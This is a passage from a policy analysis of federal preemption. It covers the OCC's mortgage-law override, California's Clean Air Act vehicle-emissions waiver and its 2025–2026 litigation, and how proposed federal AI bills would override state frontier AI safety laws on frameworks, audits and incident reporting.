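The 1.4% calculated above leaves out the effect on competitors. In the 2015 draft by Di Maggio and colleagues, other lenders' loans became 3.5% more likely to default in counties where national banks competed strongly. Applying that increase to every nonprime loan from a state-regulated lender adds about 31,000 foreclosures and brings the total to roughly 4% of nonprime foreclosures. This surely overstates the effect on competitors.

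Di Maggio and Kermani's county comparison allows for a larger effect because it includes the damage from a bigger local boom and bust. The estimated gap in serious delinquency rates between the counties where national banks were most and least prominent was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with a serious delinquency rate of 4.8%. If the effect in a typical county was half that size, the override explains 11% to 16% of serious delinquencies in strong-law states and a smaller share nationally. But this result is statistically fragile, as described in the previous section, so it works better as an upper limit than as an estimate.

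On this evidence, the OCC's override probably accounts for between less than 1% and about 10% of the country's mortgage defaults in the crisis, and the lower half of that range has better support. The range excludes the effect of the thrifts' exemption, which no one has measured. It also excludes the effect of any laws the states might have passed after 2004 had they been able to cover every lender. No one can convert the range into a share of the crisis itself, because the panic of 2008 also depended on how much financial firms had borrowed and which of them held the losses.

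## The California vehicle-emissions waiver

When the OCC overrode state lending laws in 2004, no state could apply for an exception. Congress overrode state emissions rules for new cars in 1967, but included an exception in the same statute. A federal agency must usually let California set its own standards, and other states may then copy them. Opponents of preemption can point out that strict state rules have coexisted with a national car market under this arrangement for almost 60 years.

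### How the Clean Air Act limits carmakers to two standards

Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act bars states from setting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles or engines. It also bars them from requiring their own emissions inspection before a new car's first sale. States keep their power to regulate how people use registered cars.

Section 209(b) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for any state that had adopted its own vehicle standards before March 30, 1966, and only California had done so. California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. It can therefore accept a looser limit on one pollutant to get a tighter limit on another.

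According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the EPA must refuse a waiver if it makes any one of three findings:

1. California's determination was arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it had no reasonable basis.
2. California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions."
3. The standards are inconsistent with section 202(a), which governs the EPA's own vehicle standards and requires attention to feasibility, cost and the time manufacturers need.

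The EPA therefore does not decide whether California's policy is wise, and it cannot rewrite a California rule. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that anyone opposing a waiver must persuade the agency to refuse it. If they fail, California gets the waiver even when the EPA's administrator would have chosen a different standard.

Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states with federally approved air-quality plans adopt California's standards without the EPA's approval. Under the U.S. Code, their standards must be "identical" to California's, and they must give manufacturers at least two years' notice. According to FindLaw's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, these states may not block the sale of a car that California has certified, or do anything that would force a manufacturer to build a "third vehicle."

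Suppose the federal limit on some pollutant is 10 units per mile and California gets a waiver for a limit of 6. New York can keep the federal limit or adopt California's. It cannot set a limit of 5, or adopt the limit of 6 and add its own test that would require different equipment. Even if every eligible state adopted California's limit, a manufacturer would face only two standards and could meet both by selling cars built to California's limit everywhere.

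This design works less well for a sales quota than for an exhaust limit. There are still only two standards, but offering the same cars everywhere no longer guarantees compliance. If several states require a certain share of car sales to be electric, a manufacturer can miss the quota in states where buyers are less interested in electric cars.

### Why California got the exception

California's legislature ordered statewide standards for car exhaust in 1959, before Congress passed its first law on vehicle emissions in 1965. When Congress considered preemption in 1967, manufacturers feared having to meet 51 sets of requirements, one federal and 50 from the states.

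Congress at first leaned toward preempting all 50 states, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), but California's delegation won an exception. The delegation argued that California's smog was unusually bad and that its regulators had experience the rest of the country could use. Representative John Moss called the state's program "a unique laboratory" for developing pollution controls.

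The smog argument supports separate California rules only while the state's air is unusually dirty, and only for the pollutants that make it so. Under the experimentation argument, California should have room to try things the federal government hasn't tried, whatever the pollutant. Congress wrote the smog argument into the statute as the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test and left the experimentation argument mostly in the legislative record. That choice largely led to the later fights over greenhouse gases, which do not cause local smog.

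Congress revisited the waiver twice and expanded it both times. In 1977 it dropped the requirement that each California standard be stricter than its federal counterpart, so California may now compare its standards as a whole with the federal ones. In 1990 it created a similar system for off-road engines, such as those in bulldozers and lawnmowers. That system bars all states from regulating a few categories, including new locomotives and small farm and construction engines.

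### One request, from state rule to federal decision

In August 2022, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator, approved a rule called Advanced Clean Cars II. Starting with model year 2026, the rule set emission limits for cars with combustion engines and required manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission vehicles. The sales requirement would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

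CARB had to hold its own public proceedings before adopting the rule and then find that California's standards were still at least as protective as the federal ones. It asked the EPA for a waiver on May 22, 2023. The EPA announced the request, held a hearing, took written comments and concluded that opponents had not established any of the three grounds for refusal. It published its decision to grant the waiver on January 6, 2025, more than 19 months after the request and two weeks before a new president took office.

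California could not enforce the rule while it waited for the EPA to decide on the waiver. This gave the EPA some control over a policy it had almost no power to reject, because an agency can delay a rule it dislikes.

In January 2025, CARB withdrew its applications for rules on truck fleets and locomotives because the EPA had not acted on them in time. It also withdrew parts of two other applications. Withdrawals don't count as denials, so the official record makes California's success rate look somewhat better than it was.

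### California's record and its influence on federal rules

That record is still lopsided. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 100 requests since 1967, one denial and, before 2025, one withdrawal of a waiver. The State of California's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, counts more than 75 waivers. The higher count includes rulings that a new rule fell within the scope of an earlier waiver, which probably explains most of the difference.

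Several California requirements later became federal ones. In 1988 California first required cars to have systems that monitor their own emissions equipment, and Congress required them nationwide two years later. The California Air Resources Board adopted tighter exhaust limits in 1989, and Congress used them as the basis for federal limits that took effect in stages from model year 1994. The federal limits reduced the nitrogen oxides a new car could emit from 1.0 gram per mile to 0.4. In 2002 California became the first state to pass a law limiting greenhouse gases from cars, and the first federal standards followed in 2010.

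Other states have extended California's influence further by copying its standards. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. CARB estimates that, together with California, they accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in 2023, and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles. But few of California's rules apply across that whole market, because states choose which ones to copy. In 2019, for example, 14 other states had adopted its greenhouse-gas standards, but only 12 of those had also adopted its zero-emission sales requirement.

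### How much of the cleaner air California can claim

Emissions standards in general have worked very well. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee, Shapiro and van Benthem, 2023) found that new American vehicles emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than they did in the 1960s. Using several methods and about 50 years of data, the paper concluded that exhaust standards caused most of the decline.

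That result covers federal and state standards together, and separating California's contribution is much harder. Economists studying the mortgage override could compare lenders it freed with lenders it did not. Comparing California with other states would miss much of California's effect on the country, because other states copied its rules, Congress adopted some of them, and manufacturers may have sold California cars elsewhere. It could also exaggerate the waiver's effect on California's own air, because the state also regulates gasoline and inspects older cars, which it can do without this waiver.

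How much credit California deserves also depends on what the federal government would have done without its example. Suppose California cuts its limit on nitrogen oxides from 1.0 to 0.4 grams per mile, and the federal government adopts the same limit three years later. A car driven 12,000 miles a year then emits 7.2 kilograms less annually. If the federal government would have acted on that date anyway, California deserves credit only for three model years of cars sold in California and the states that copied its limit. If the federal government would otherwise have acted ten years after California, California also deserves credit for seven model years of cars across the whole country. No one can observe what would have happened, although the emissions-monitoring rule and the 1989 limits show that California often acted first.

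Most of California's effect on greenhouse gases between 2012 and 2020 must have come through federal policy. After the EPA granted a waiver in 2009, California agreed to treat cars that met the federal greenhouse-gas standards as meeting its own, so manufacturers could build one fleet for the whole country. California's separate standard required little more of those cars, but the prospect of enforcing it had helped bring manufacturers and federal officials to the agreement.

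California's standards have helped cut car pollution so much that, according to CARB, leaf blowers, lawnmowers and similar small equipment now emit more smog-forming pollution in the state than all its passenger cars combined. Federal standards also contributed, and CARB made the comparison while arguing for stricter rules on small equipment. The air pollution that justified the waiver is still a problem, and tens of millions of Californians live in regions with some of the worst air in the country.

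### The first zero-emission mandate and the cost of a wrong guess

CARB's greatest failure under the waiver was its first attempt to require electric cars. In 1990 it ordered the largest manufacturers to make 2% of the new cars they offered in California emission-free by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice, that meant battery-powered cars. The EPA granted a waiver for the rule in 1993.

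Batteries improved more slowly than CARB had expected. They were heavy and expensive, and the cars could not go far between charges. In 1996 CARB dropped the requirements for the years before 2003, and in return manufacturers promised to build some demonstration vehicles and sell cleaner gasoline cars nationwide. Manufacturers later sued over a revised version of the requirements, and a federal judge blocked it in 2002. The next year CARB let them meet most of the requirement with hybrids and very clean gasoline cars. General Motors took back most of the electric cars it had leased to drivers and scrapped them.

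Supporters say the mandate prompted research that later went into hybrids and modern electric cars. That is plausible but hard to prove, since Japanese manufacturers were developing hybrids for several markets at once. The EPA reviewed the mandate but did not catch its unrealistic deadline. Section 209(b) allowed the agency to consider feasibility, but the agency gave California's judgment great weight, as courts expected.

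The mistake was also contained. California and the few states that had copied the mandate bore most of its direct cost, and CARB could correct it without an act of Congress. A federal quota based on the same forecast would have applied nationwide.

Other policies can clean the air at lower cost than even successful exhaust standards. Jacobsen and his co-authors point out that the standards apply only to new vehicles, while older ones produce most of the pollution. If a standard makes new cars more expensive, some people will keep their old ones longer. The economists concluded that tighter standards would still do more good than harm, but that higher registration fees for dirty vehicles would do even more good. Their criticism applies equally to federal and California standards, so it gives no reason to prefer one government over the other.

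### Does one state set national policy?

Manufacturers and their allies in Congress object less to having a second standard than to California writing it. Representative Bill Johnson told a 2023 House hearing that Congress "never directed California to dictate America's vehicle emissions." *Rep. Hageman Moves to Terminate California's Hijacking of National Emissions Standards*, a 2026 statement from Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office, makes the same complaint in its title and adds that the rules raise costs for consumers. The EPA now argues that waivers have "prospective, national effects" because so many states follow California.

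This argument has an economic basis. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year in the United States, 120,000 of them in California, and a cleaner version costs it $60 million a year in engineering and testing. If only California requires that version, the added cost is $500 per car sold there. If states with 40% of the market require it, the added cost falls to $150 per car, and the company may decide to sell only the cleaner version nationwide. A buyer in Texas would then pay for equipment that neither Congress nor the Texas legislature required.

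Section 177 makes the accountability problem worse because it gives manufacturers uniformity partly by limiting self-government in the states that adopt California's standards. A Colorado legislator who likes most of a California standard must accept all of it or none, and Coloradans cannot vote out the California officials who wrote it.

California's defenders can fairly reply that every other state using its standards chose to, and that most states haven't. Congress created the arrangement, strengthened it in 1977 and left it in place in 1990, so California is using authority that federal law gives it. Some businesses also rely on the stricter rules. Genevieve Cullen, who led a trade association for electric transportation, told the 2023 hearing that companies had "made substantial investments" under the existing rules.

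Consent is a weaker reply for the Texas buyer, who had no influence on either decision. But buyers are affected in the same way whenever a large customer changes what is profitable for a manufacturer to build. The objection is strongest when a state orders companies to change what they sell, as California did with its 2035 rule, because manufacturers might raise the price of gasoline cars everywhere to subsidize electric ones. It is weaker for an exhaust filter that adds little to the price and also cleans the air in Texas.

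Ohio and other states argued that the Constitution bars Congress from giving California more power than the rest. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this argument in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), noting that no court had ever applied such an equal-treatment rule to laws based on Congress's power over interstate commerce.

The waiver is a counterexample to the claim that a national market cannot function beside stricter state rules. Manufacturers have designed, certified and sold cars nationwide under two standards since the late 1960s, and the stricter rules have recently covered up to two-fifths of new cars. The waiver doesn't refute the more modest claim that 50 different standards would be unworkable, because section 177 prevents states from trying that. It also doesn't show that a second standard is cheap, or that the state will always choose a sensible one.

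### Greenhouse gases and the meaning of "need"

The waiver caused little conflict for about 40 years, until CARB asked in December 2005 to enforce the greenhouse-gas standards it had written under the 2002 law. The EPA refused in 2008, the only denial on record. It reasoned that greenhouse gases spread evenly around the globe, so California did not need its own standards to address conditions specific to the state.

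In 2009, under President Obama, the EPA reversed itself. It considered whether California needed its vehicle program as a whole, and the state's persistent smog clearly showed the need. In 2013 the agency granted another waiver, for Advanced Clean Cars I, a set of rules covering greenhouse gases and zero-emission vehicle sales through model year 2025.

In 2019, the first Trump administration returned to the narrower question and withdrew the greenhouse-gas and zero-emission parts of that waiver for model years 2021 and later. It also argued that the federal fuel-economy statute preempted both sets of standards, because a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns. After the withdrawal, 14 other states and the District of Columbia could no longer legally enforce the greenhouse-gas standards, because section 177 lets them copy only standards that California has permission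 to enforce.

In March 2022 the Biden administration restored the waiver, saying that the EPA had little power to revoke a waiver once granted and should not have considered the fuel-economy statute. The appeals court upheld the restoration in *Ohio v. EPA*. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that fuel producers could bring their challenge and sent the case back. In 2026 the case was on hold at the EPA's request.

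Both readings have some support in the statute's text. The second ground for refusal is that California does not need "such State standards," which could mean the particular standards in the request. But California must judge its standards "in the aggregate" under the same statute, and it would be odd for the EPA to judge them one by one. The broad reading has a practical weakness, because California can hardly fail the test as long as Los Angeles has smog. The narrow reading has the opposite problem, since it would let the EPA reject any rule that contributes little by itself, and states usually reduce pollution through many such rules.

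Carmakers typically plan new models several years ahead, but between 2008 and 2022 the federal position on California's greenhouse-gas standards changed three times. Each change came after a new president took office or in anticipation of a court fight over the previous administration's policy. Throughout that period, the EPA approved California's ordinary smog rules under presidents of both parties. The waiver was much less durable when California used it for climate policy that one party opposed than when both parties agreed with its purpose.

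### The resolutions of June 2025

In February 2025 the second Trump administration sent three waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets Congress cancel a federal agency's rule by resolution. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Once it becomes law, the agency cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new statute allowing it, so a later EPA could not easily undo the cancellation.

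One of the three waivers was for Advanced Clean Cars II. The others covered a requirement to sell zero-emission trucks and a limit on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, so this time the opponents targeted limits on the kind of pollution that had justified the waiver in 1967, as well as climate policy.

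It was doubtful that the act, which covers rules, applied to waivers. The EPA had always classified waivers as orders, which settle a particular case. GAO, Congress's audit office, had agreed in 2023 and again in March 2025, observing that each waiver gave one state a form of permission. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, reached the same conclusion. Even Senator Mike Lee, who wanted to abolish the waiver, had written in 2024 that Congress could not review waivers under the act. Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks the Power to Overturn California's Car Waiver* (2025) made the academic case for that view.

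Senate leaders bypassed the parliamentarian by voting to make anything an agency submits as a rule eligible for the fast procedure. In the Congressional Record's *H.J. Res. 88* (2025), Senator Shelley Moore Capito called the use of the act "appropriate and correct" and California's rule a "job-killing electric vehicle mandate." Toyota, General Motors and other manufacturers had lobbied for relief. All three resolutions narrowly passed the Senate, and President Trump signed them on June 12, 2025.

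Everyone agrees that Congress could have canceled the waivers, or repealed section 209(b), with an ordinary statute, but they disagree about whether 51 Senate votes were enough. The waiver had been secure for decades mainly because opponents needed 60 senators to change the law, and the Senate removed that protection with a procedural vote.

### Where the lawsuits stand

California and ten other states sued on the day the president signed the resolutions. They argue that the EPA had no authority to relabel the waivers and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers. "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law," the government responded in a motion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025).

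The states then amended their complaint, and the government filed a new motion to dismiss. Judge Haywood Gilliam heard it on February 19, 2026. California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reported that he saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but suggested that California's argument was legally untested. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reported that he also said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling. That court had refused to overturn another resolution passed under the same act. The case was still pending in early November 2026.

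The states seem to be right about what the Congressional Review Act covers, because GAO, the parliamentarian and the EPA's own past decisions all support them. They may still lose in court, because the act bars courts from reviewing steps taken under it, and judges rarely ask whether a chamber of Congress followed its own procedures in passing a bill that the president then signed.

In June 2026 the EPA tried the same method on four more waivers, including the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver that had ended the original dispute. The others were the 2013 Advanced Clean Cars I waiver, the 2022 decision restoring it, and a 2024 waiver for lawnmowers and other small equipment. California sued ten days later, before Congress had voted, so this time a judge could rule on the agency's conduct without setting aside an act of Congress.

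On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington issued a preliminary injunction. She found the EPA's action probably unlawful and ordered the agency to restore the earlier situation as far as it could. She wrote that the agency "cannot say one thing to Congress while ignoring any consequence" of classifying the waivers as rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed on September 15 (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*).

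Republican lawmakers had already introduced resolutions against the four waivers, but the Senate did not hold the vote expected in September. By November it had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). On November 4, Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to reverse Howell's ruling, arguing that she had interfered with Congress's authority over its own rules.

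The four waivers that the EPA sent to Congress in 2026 therefore remain in force for now, while the three that Congress disapproved in 2025 do not. The federal government has also sued CARB, reviving the argument that the fuel-economy statute preempts California's greenhouse-gas standards and zero-emission sales requirements. If it wins, a future EPA could not restore those rules by granting another waiver, because a waiver lifts only the Clean Air Act's ban.

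## State frontier AI safety laws and the federal bills that would override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws, while Congress has yet to enact a comprehensive AI statute. By contrast, Congress preempted state emissions standards for new cars before most states had written any. A federal AI bill has to deal with existing state laws, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 do so in very different ways.

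### What the three state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on model developers. It also included a much-disputed requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois's SB 315 was still awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, but *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, counts it among the enacted laws.

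California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

All three laws require large developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Each company decides most of what its framework contains. The heavier duties depend on revenue as well as computing power, and in California they apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS.

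| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days (24 hours if lives are at immediate risk) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
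| Ownership filings with a state agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The most important difference between these laws is that Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York do not. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In Illinois, an outside auditor has to check whether the company did so. In California and New York, the public can read the promise but relies mainly on the company itself, an employee or the state attorney general to find out whether the company kept it. Legislators included outside evaluation in early or intermediate versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but removed it before the governors signed them.

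A $1 million fine is small for any developer that SB 53 treats as large, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The laws probably work less through fines than through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the state attorneys general who enforce them in California and New York.

CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that resembled what the leading companies already did became law. If a federal law overrode those state laws, some developers would still publish frameworks, but they could weaken or withdraw them without breaking the law.

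### Meeting a state duty by following a federal rule

The legislators who wrote these laws expected federal rules to follow, so each law lets a developer satisfy certain state duties by complying with a federal standard. As Morrison Foerster explains, a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state requirement. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard. The state treats the developer as compliant as long as it does, but a breach of the federal standard violates state law.

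Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours and California accepts that rule. A developer that files its declaration to follow the federal rule then has a single reporting procedure. But if it reports an incident on the sixth day, California can penalize it for missing the 72-hour deadline, even though the report would have met the state's own 15-day deadline.

In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports. Illinois's version also covers frameworks and audits, so a developer there could meet most of its main duties by complying with a sufficiently strong federal law.

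These clauses give companies some of the uniformity that preemption would, but state officials still decide whether the federal rule is good enough and can still take violators to court. Morrison Foerster adds that the clauses weaken any argument that a future federal law preempts the state laws by implication, since a developer following the federal rule would not face a conflicting state one. The clauses would not protect the state laws from an express preemption clause. They also do not help a company that objects to differences between New York's and California's laws until there is a federal standard for the states to accept.

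### Federal efforts before June 2026

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject the moratorium on state AI laws. Its sponsors had cut it from ten years to five in search of a compromise, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It would have blocked state laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models and automated decision systems, but not those that made AI easier to adopt. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, describes it as replacing nearly every AI-specific state law with "essentially nothing." It was a pure moratorium, one of the designs set out at the start. Newsom and Hochul signed their states' laws within six months of its defeat.

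The Trump administration then tried to discourage state laws without new legislation. America's AI Action Plan, released the same month as the Senate vote, recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work. In December 2025 an executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws.

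An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this order was not preemption in any of the forms described earlier. The task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law already displaces the state's rule. A state that loses funding over its law still keeps the law. The communications commission's review is closer to what the OCC did in 2004, because the commission could use it as a first step toward interpreting an old statute to override state rules. But the OCC had explicit authority over national banks, and the commission would need to find a statute that gives it comparable authority over AI developers.

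In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on AI. CSIS summarizes them as a short, seven-part document calling for a light federal framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. Such a framework would set a ceiling on state regulation, and the recommendations gave little sign that it would include strict federal duties.

The administration's position on federal oversight moved somewhat after April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering a process requiring models with serious security implications to be "proven safe" before release. The order that President Trump signed in June was weaker, setting up a voluntary program in which companies give the government access to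 models before releasing them. In September several companies also signed a voluntary White House accord, and Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Voluntary commitments do not displace state law, but they also do not give anyone the right to sue if a company abandons them.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal on June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them. Their draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, contained the three-year bar on state rules on AI development described earlier. DLA Piper concluded that the draft could preempt all three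 frontier laws.

The draft would also have overridden state laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk. A Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) names two in California. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The draft would have kept transparency duties only for frontier developers. Part of SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. In its place, the draft directed a federal agency to develop voluntary standards. The same clause would therefore have blocked state laws on frontier safety, where the draft imposed real federal duties, and these two laws, where it imposed almost none.

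The Institute for Law & AI said Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." The bill that followed in July went in that direction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the same six members introduced it on July 23 and that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House science committee. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs from the June draft in several important ways.

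| Provision | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules barred | Any law that specifically regulates model development | New obligations on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long the bar lasts | Three years | No end date |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Licensed auditor every six months for large developers | Annual compliance audit for large developers, plus licensed assessments every six months for the very largest |
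| Whistleblower protection | Bans retaliation | None |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Yes |

Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, an organization that promotes AI auditing, praised the July bill's narrower preemption and its auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The preemption is narrower in subject than the June draft's, which would have expired after three years, but it is permanent, so a state that objects to it would need Congress to change the law.

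The bill also changed which companies count as large. The June text, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), set the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million. The July bill uses a three-year period and requires only $50 million in revenue, but at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A new laboratory that has spent $3 billion on its models and earned $100 million would escape California's heavier duties but come under the federal ones. An established software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent a total of $500 million on AI would come under California's heavier duties but escape the federal ones.

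### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 of the July bill, its preemption section, defines three covered subjects, bars certain state obligations in those subjects, and lists the powers that states keep.

One covered subject is transparency, which includes telling a state or anyone else how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its safety tests found, and which of a model's capabilities bear on those risks. Another is outside review, which covers audits, certification and auditors' access to models. It also covers any rule about catastrophic risk that requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model, so a state could not set up its own licensing system. The last is incident reporting, including reports of stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control and failed safety measures.

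No state may "adopt or enforce" a law on these subjects that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The bill does not define "new," and whether the three existing state laws would survive depends on what that word means.

It could refer to time, in which case states could enforce obligations already in force when the bill became law but could not add new ones. The change in wording from June to July supports this interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June draft would have barred states from "continuing in effect" any law it covered, and the July bill has no such phrase. The three laws would then survive, but Michigan and Massachusetts could not pass the similar bills they have pending. New York's power to write regulations under RAISE would also lose much of its value, because later regulations could not add duties.

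"New" could also mean additional to what federal law requires. A state could then repeat the federal duties and enforce them, but the bill would preempt any stricter state duty, regardless of when the state enacted it. This interpretation fits the sponsors' stated purpose better. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the bill creates "a uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting, and the standard would not be uniform if three states kept different rules. The words "or enforce" also give this interpretation some support, though the bill would need them even if it barred only state laws passed later.

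The textual argument for sparing existing laws seems somewhat stronger, because Congress can say explicitly that a state law may not continue in effect, and the sponsors had done so a month earlier. But a developer facing a state lawsuit would certainly argue that existing laws are preempted too. If the sponsors agree on what they meant, they could settle the question by adding one sentence.

The savings clause protects four kinds of state law:

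1. Laws that apply generally and do not target AI developers, such as those on fraud or defective products.
2. Laws on how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI systems, provided they put no substantive duty on developers over model development, training, evaluation or release.
3. Laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI systems.
4. Rules for the state government's own purchase and use of AI.

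The last of these could matter more than it seems. A state could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that had not passed an audit of the state's choosing. A developer could decline the audit, but a large state is an important customer.

The preemption clause in Section 9 also covers more developers than the bill's federal duties do. The duties apply to frontier developers, while the clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. The mismatch may not matter for transparency and audits, because those provisions refer to "catastrophic risks," which the bill defines in terms of frontier models. But the incident provision covers safety and security incidents involving "an AI model." A new state law might, for example, require the developer of a specialized model for designing viruses, built with far less than 10^26 operations, to report a theft of the model. That law would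 seem to fall within the ban, and no federal duty would replace it. A court might avoid that result by relying on the provision's heading, which refers to "frontier AI," but writing the limit into the text would be safer.

### Three state rules under the bill

Illinois's audit requirement falls within a covered subject, so whether the state can keep enforcing it depends on what "new" means. If "new" refers to when a requirement was adopted, Illinois can keep enforcing its own. If it refers to duties beyond the federal ones, a court would compare the two audits. The July bill would require a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, so Illinois could keep whatever part of its requirement matched that audit. The hypothetical audit rule from the start of the discussion, which also sends the auditor's report to the state attorney general, would fail under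 either reading if a state adopted it after the federal law and it went beyond the federal audit.

A shutdown rule like the one in SB 1047 would fare better. If a state required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model that they control, section 9 would not expressly preempt the rule, because it requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. But the state could not require developers to publish descriptions of their shutdown systems or have outsiders test them, so it would have trouble getting proof that they had complied.

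The bill thus overrides the mild rules that states have passed but, at least on its face, leaves room for the more intrusive rules they have rejected. Developers could still challenge an intrusive rule by arguing that Congress meant federal officials to decide when a model must stop. Under *Geier*, a case about airbags, a court can find that a state rule obstructs a federal scheme even where no express clause bars the rule.

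California's whistleblower protection would probably survive intact, because it restricts how a company treats employees who report dangers, and none of the covered subjects deals with that. The two states that protect whistleblowers also require developers to tell employees about their rights and give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. Those duties involve communication, but not the disclosure of safety practices or test results that section 9 covers.

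Preserving state whistleblower protections would be valuable because the July bill offers no substitute. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations of the bill. But many violations involve no critical safety incident, and the bill would not stop a company from firing the person who reported one.

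### What the July bill offers in return

The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. This goes beyond state laws that leave most of the frameworks' content to developers. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They would have to file ownership details too, as they must in New York and Illinois.

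The bill's strongest addition would require the very largest developers to have a federally licensed auditor judge whether their frameworks are good enough. This would apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending across three years. An ordinary compliance audit checks only whether a company does what its framework says. A company that promises one test a year and runs it would pass, even if its models improve so fast that a yearly test is nearly useless. The licensed auditors would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, they would have seven days to report it.

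Auditors would accept a developer's safety measures if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance of an unprecedented event, so much would depend on the auditor's judgment and independence.

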